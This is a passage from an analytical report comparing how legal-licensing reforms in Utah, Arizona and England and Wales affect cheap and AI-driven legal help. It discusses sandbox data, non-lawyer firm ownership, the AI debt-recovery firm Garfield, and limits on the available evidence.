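| Most US states | Lawyers | Lawyers, with narrow exceptions |
| Arizona | Anyone, if the firm has a licence | Lawyers, and licensed paraprofessionals in some fields |
| Utah's pilot scheme | Anyone the state's Supreme Court approves | Also non-lawyers and software the Court approves |
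| England and Wales | Anyone, if the firm has a licence | Anyone, on most subjects |

The right-hand column matters more for AI. Changing ownership rules lets investors pay for a law firm's software, but the firm still needs lawyers to give the advice.

### Utah's sandbox

In August 2020 Utah's Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox, which lets approved providers do things that would normally break the rules while a regulator monitors them. A provider can ask for a waiver of the ban on non-lawyer ownership, the ban on unauthorized practice, or both. A state office assesses the application and the Court decides. The office then collects data from the provider and checks for three kinds of harm: clients getting a wrong or unsuitable legal result, failing to use their legal rights, or buying a service they did not need.

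Utah's scheme grew quickly at first. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024, 105 providers had applied and 51 were authorized. Together they had delivered 76,216 services, up from 612 in February 2021.

Very little of this was AI working alone. Lawyers and their staff, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved, delivered about four fifths of the services. Non-lawyers, a category that includes both people and software, delivered the rest, also with a lawyer involved. The state's figures therefore don't show how many people got help from software, let alone from AI. The Court authorized only one provider in the most innovative of the office's three categories, and that provider withdrew before launching. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) concludes that the sandbox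 has not attracted the kinds of technology regulators perhaps hoped for.

The office audited three providers and found no substantial harm. By January 2024 it had also received only 14 complaints, or one for about every 5,400 services. Nine alleged one of the three harms, or one for every 8,468 services. But people who receive bad legal advice often don't know it. If only one in 100 harmed clients complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or about one for every 85 services. Nobody keeps comparable figures for ordinary law firms, so even the true rate would not show whether sandbox providers harmed clients more often than law firms do.

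There is even less evidence that the reforms helped consumers. The Court wrote in 2023 that it had "very little data" on the question. In a survey that year, providers judged that they had met or exceeded expectations on about three quarters of their own goals, but this is weak evidence of how their clients' cases turned out. The services were also mostly in the wrong fields to test the claim about AI. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common at first, followed later by business, immigration and military matters. Housing was never among the top four, and dropped out of the published rankings after August 2022.

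The sandbox was probably too small to change the outcome gap anyway. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel's *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), a later part of the same study, estimates how many court cases the sandbox could have affected in its first three years. The researchers counted one legal problem for each of about 24,000 clients. They assumed that 38 to 49 percent of these problems would involve a court, and that about four fifths of those clients would otherwise have had no lawyer. That leaves 7,300 to 9,600 cases, or 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the civil and family cases filed in Utah. Even if the services had raised the success rate in these cases by 20 percentage points, the average across all cases would have risen by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

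Cornett and colleagues also estimate that each dollar spent on the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 in social value. This figure depends on assumptions about what clients and courts would otherwise have spent, and it does not measure what happened to people's cases.

### Why Utah narrowed the scheme

From 2023 the Court made the sandbox much harder to enter. It first required providers to show that they would reach people the legal market was failing to serve, and in September 2024 it required those people to be in Utah. Providers that did not qualify had to leave. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) counted only 11 providers in the sandbox by the end of April 2025.

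Harm to clients does not seem to have been the main reason. The office was short of staff, volunteers made many of the regulatory decisions, and grants had paid for the first two years. The Court did not want to spend its limited money on providers that did little for people in need. Sandbox leaders told Cornett and colleagues that resistance from parts of the legal profession had also shaped the rules. Stanford Law School adds that regulators were worried about Arizona, where personal injury firms were the main users of the looser rules.

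The narrower scheme has a better aim, but its new fee is higher for smaller providers. Providers used to pay $250 a year plus 0.5 percent of their sandbox revenue, so one with $100,000 in revenue would have paid $750. The office later announced a flat annual fee of $5,000, which is cheaper only for providers with more than $950,000 in revenue. Few services for poor tenants are likely to earn that much.

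One result from Utah does support the claim about licensing. According to Stanford Law School, Utah's sandbox included nonprofits that focused on people with low incomes, while Arizona, which had changed only its ownership rule for firms, had none. The Stanford researchers take this as a sign that the ban on unauthorized practice matters most to the poorest. The evidence covers only a handful of organizations, but it fits the case of Upsolve, which wanted to give free advice in New York and needed no investors to do it.

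### Arizona's investors and paraprofessionals

Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyer ownership and began licensing "alternative business structures", firms that non-lawyers may own or invest in. Engstrom and colleagues counted 19 in 2022 and 136 in April 2025. Most served individuals rather than companies, which could improve access to justice, but a growing share worked on personal injury and mass litigation, often with money from private equity funds or companies that finance lawsuits.

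People with good injury claims could already get a lawyer without paying in advance, because the lawyer takes a share of the winnings. If a claim settles for $60,000 and the lawyer takes a third, the firm earns $20,000. A tenant who successfully fights an eviction usually receives no money to pay a lawyer with. It is therefore not surprising that investors who could fund any kind of legal work mostly chose injury claims.

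Other licences went to businesses that serve large companies. KPMG, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, received one in February 2025, and the legal AI company Eudia launched an Arizona firm for corporate legal departments later that year. Arizona's rule has let AI companies own law firms, but the best-known example so far serves clients who already had lawyers.

An investigation by the *Arizona Republic* found that more than a dozen licensed firms had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws (summarized in LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest*, 2026). At least half of the licensed firms did business in other states, and only about a tenth emphasized Arizona in their marketing. Some worked more like call centres, finding clients and passing their cases to other lawyers. Several members of the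 committee that advises the court on licences were also paid to advise applicants.

The Stanford researchers had found little evidence of harm in Arizona, but they relied on published disciplinary orders, while the newspaper interviewed clients and read court records. The two accounts can therefore both be true. Natalie Knowlton, one of the researchers, replied that she had yet to see data on whether these firms harm clients more often than ordinary firms do. That is a fair reason not to judge non-lawyer ownership by the investigation alone, but it is not evidence that the firms serve poor Arizonans, as some had hoped they would.

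Arizona has since tightened its rules. The Arizona Supreme Court (2025) refused a licence to Summit National Law Group because its plan centred on raising investment capital and would benefit Arizona residents only incidentally. The court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-31* (2026) now requires all licensed firms to serve people in Arizona, at least in part. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026), firms must also provide legal services themselves and not only refer clients elsewhere. The new rules don't require firms to serve people who cannot afford a lawyer. When the licensing committee recommended another applicant, DMX Partners, in June 2026, the members who voted against it were concerned about the lack of access to legal services, according to the court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026).

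Arizona's other reform is closer to what the claim requires. Since 2021 the state has licensed legal paraprofessionals, who are not lawyers but may advise and represent clients in certain civil, family, criminal and administrative cases. *Assessing Arizona's Legal Paraprofessionals* reports 79 licences by the end of 2024, or about one for every 95,000 residents. The state added 25 in each of the last two years. If each paraprofessional took on 100 clients a year, they would help 7,900 people in a state of more than seven million. Good AI tools might let them handle many more cases, but the programme is currently too small to have a visible effect on the state's eviction or debt figures.

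### Free advice in England and Wales

England and Wales never had a general ban on unlicensed legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of work for authorized people, including conducting a lawsuit for someone else and speaking for them in court. A few subjects, such as immigration, have their own rules. Otherwise, anyone may tell a tenant that her notice is defective, or tell a debtor that the claim against her came too late and show her which box to tick.

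The clearest benefit of looser rules, which has little to do with AI, is that they can support free help on a large scale. Citizens Advice, a network of charities, advises more than two million people a year for free and relies on thousands of trained volunteers who are not lawyers. Upsolve's volunteers could be prosecuted in New York for doing much the same thing. But Citizens Advice also needs public money, offices and decades of experience, which a change in licensing law would not give to an American charity.

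In England and Wales, letting anyone sell legal advice has not been enough to keep people from facing the courts alone. In 2013 the government removed most family disputes, and much debt, employment and benefits work, from civil legal aid. Over the next decade, the share of private family cases in which neither side had a lawyer rose from about 13 percent to around 40 percent. Nothing replaced the lawyers these people had lost, although anyone was free to sell them cheap advice throughout that period. Many may have received some, which the figures would not show.

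For general chatbots, England and the United States barely differ in practice, because ChatGPT answers personal legal questions in both countries. This is lawful in England, while its legal position in the United States is unsettled. The British survey of people with legal disputes therefore measures demand for chatbots, not the effect of the looser rule. The two countries should differ more in specialized tools, because the makers of those tools take on more risk in the United States than in England.

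### Garfield, a law firm that runs on AI

The best-known specialized tool in England is Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts. Even under England's looser rules, Garfield needed authorization because it helps to run lawsuits, which is reserved work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most of the country's law firms, announced in May 2025 that it had approved Garfield and called it the first firm of its kind.

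Garfield takes small and medium-sized businesses through the small claims process for debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder to trial preparation. At its launch it charged £2 for a polite letter asking for payment and £50 for preparing documents such as a claim form. A solicitor charging £200 an hour would bill £52, the combined price of both, for about 16 minutes of work.

The regulator required people to supervise the software. Clients must approve each step, the system does not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for what the firm does. Garfield must also carry the same insurance as other law firms, so a client who loses a good claim through its mistake has remedies that a ChatGPT user lacks. Because its price is close to a chatbot's, Garfield gives clients an alternative to both an expensive human intermediary and an unaccountable machine.

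But Garfield helps the people who are owed money. Some of them are not rich, and a self-employed plumber with an unpaid bill of £800 needs cheap legal help as much as many tenants do. Yet the service, like the debt collector's AI in the earlier example, also makes smaller debts worth suing over, so more people without lawyers may face a claim.

A tool that helped defendants answer such claims would need less permission than Garfield did, provided that it only advised them and they filed the papers themselves. Yet the first authorized AI firm works for claimants, which suggests that money influences providers at least as much as licensing does, as it did in Arizona. There seems to be no published study of how often Garfield's clients recover their money, what happens to the people they sue, or whether England's rules have improved results for anyone on a low income.

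### Confidentiality under the English rules

In England, anyone may give legal advice, but only a lawyer's advice is privileged. American law usually gives lawyers both the privilege and the exclusive right to advise. In a 2013 case brought by the insurer Prudential, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to accountants giving the same kind of tax law advice as lawyers, because the majority thought Parliament should decide on any extension. Advice from a chatbot would presumably not be privileged either, so a British tenant's early question to one about withholding rent is as exposed to disclosure as the Californian tenant's.

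A second English privilege covers confidential communications made mainly for a lawsuit, and people without lawyers can claim it. It resembles the protection that American courts gave Warner and Morgan. No English court seems to have decided whether this privilege covers a self-represented litigant's chats with an AI tool. The tribunal's remark in *Munir* concerned lawyers' use of open tools, and other courts need not follow it. Garfield's clients are probably in a stronger position than users of ordinary chatbots, because Garfield is a regulated law firm.

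### Pilots and safe harbours

Utah's sandbox is the closest the United States has to a tested safe harbour for AI legal help, a set of conditions under which a provider knows it will not be prosecuted. The pilot ends in 2027, and the Court will then decide what to keep. Texas has had a simpler safe harbour since 1999, which exempts software that carries a clear warning, but nobody seems to have checked whether Texans without lawyers do better as a result. Washington's Supreme Court approved a pilot in late 2024, and Stanford Law School names Washington, Minnesota and Indiana as possible next comparisons.

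Other states are moving in the opposite direction, at least on ownership. Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry* reports that Illinois has outlawed fee sharing with other states' alternative business structures. Akers's *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms* reports that the court kept its ban on non-lawyer ownership in October 2026 but left room to revisit it. These decisions mostly concern investors, so they would not stop a nonprofit from advising tenants, but they do leave fewer places to compare.

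### How much the comparison can show

No study has found that people without lawyers catch up with people who have them once a state or country loosens its licensing rules, a result that would have supported the claim. There is better evidence for two smaller predictions. Free advice from non-lawyers exists on a large scale in England, and a few nonprofits serving poor people in Utah used the waivers.

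The lack of a demonstrated benefit from looser rules is weak evidence against the claim, because nobody has properly tested for one. A proper test would compare default rates and judgments in debt and eviction cases before and after a reform, in both the reformed state and a similar neighbouring state. The evaluations of Utah and Arizona instead count providers, services and complaints. Utah's detailed monthly reports stopped in January 2024, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now, and the state later removed the old reports from its website.

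Comparing England with an American state would be harder still. English tenants who face eviction can get free legal advice at court whatever their income, and England's small claims procedure is meant for people without lawyers. If an English tenant does better than one in Memphis, licensing is only one of many possible reasons. Providers also choose where to operate, and a firm that joins a sandbox may be unusually careful or may have a business model it could not defend elsewhere. Its record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if every provider had the same freedom.

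A small reform may also fail to attract services that a national one would. Some companies told Utah's regulators that they wanted to join but could not justify building a service that was legal in only one state. Suppose an AI tool for tenants costs $1 million to build and earns $20 from each user, so it needs 50,000 users to break even. That is one in 70 Utah residents, compared with one in 6,800 people across the country.
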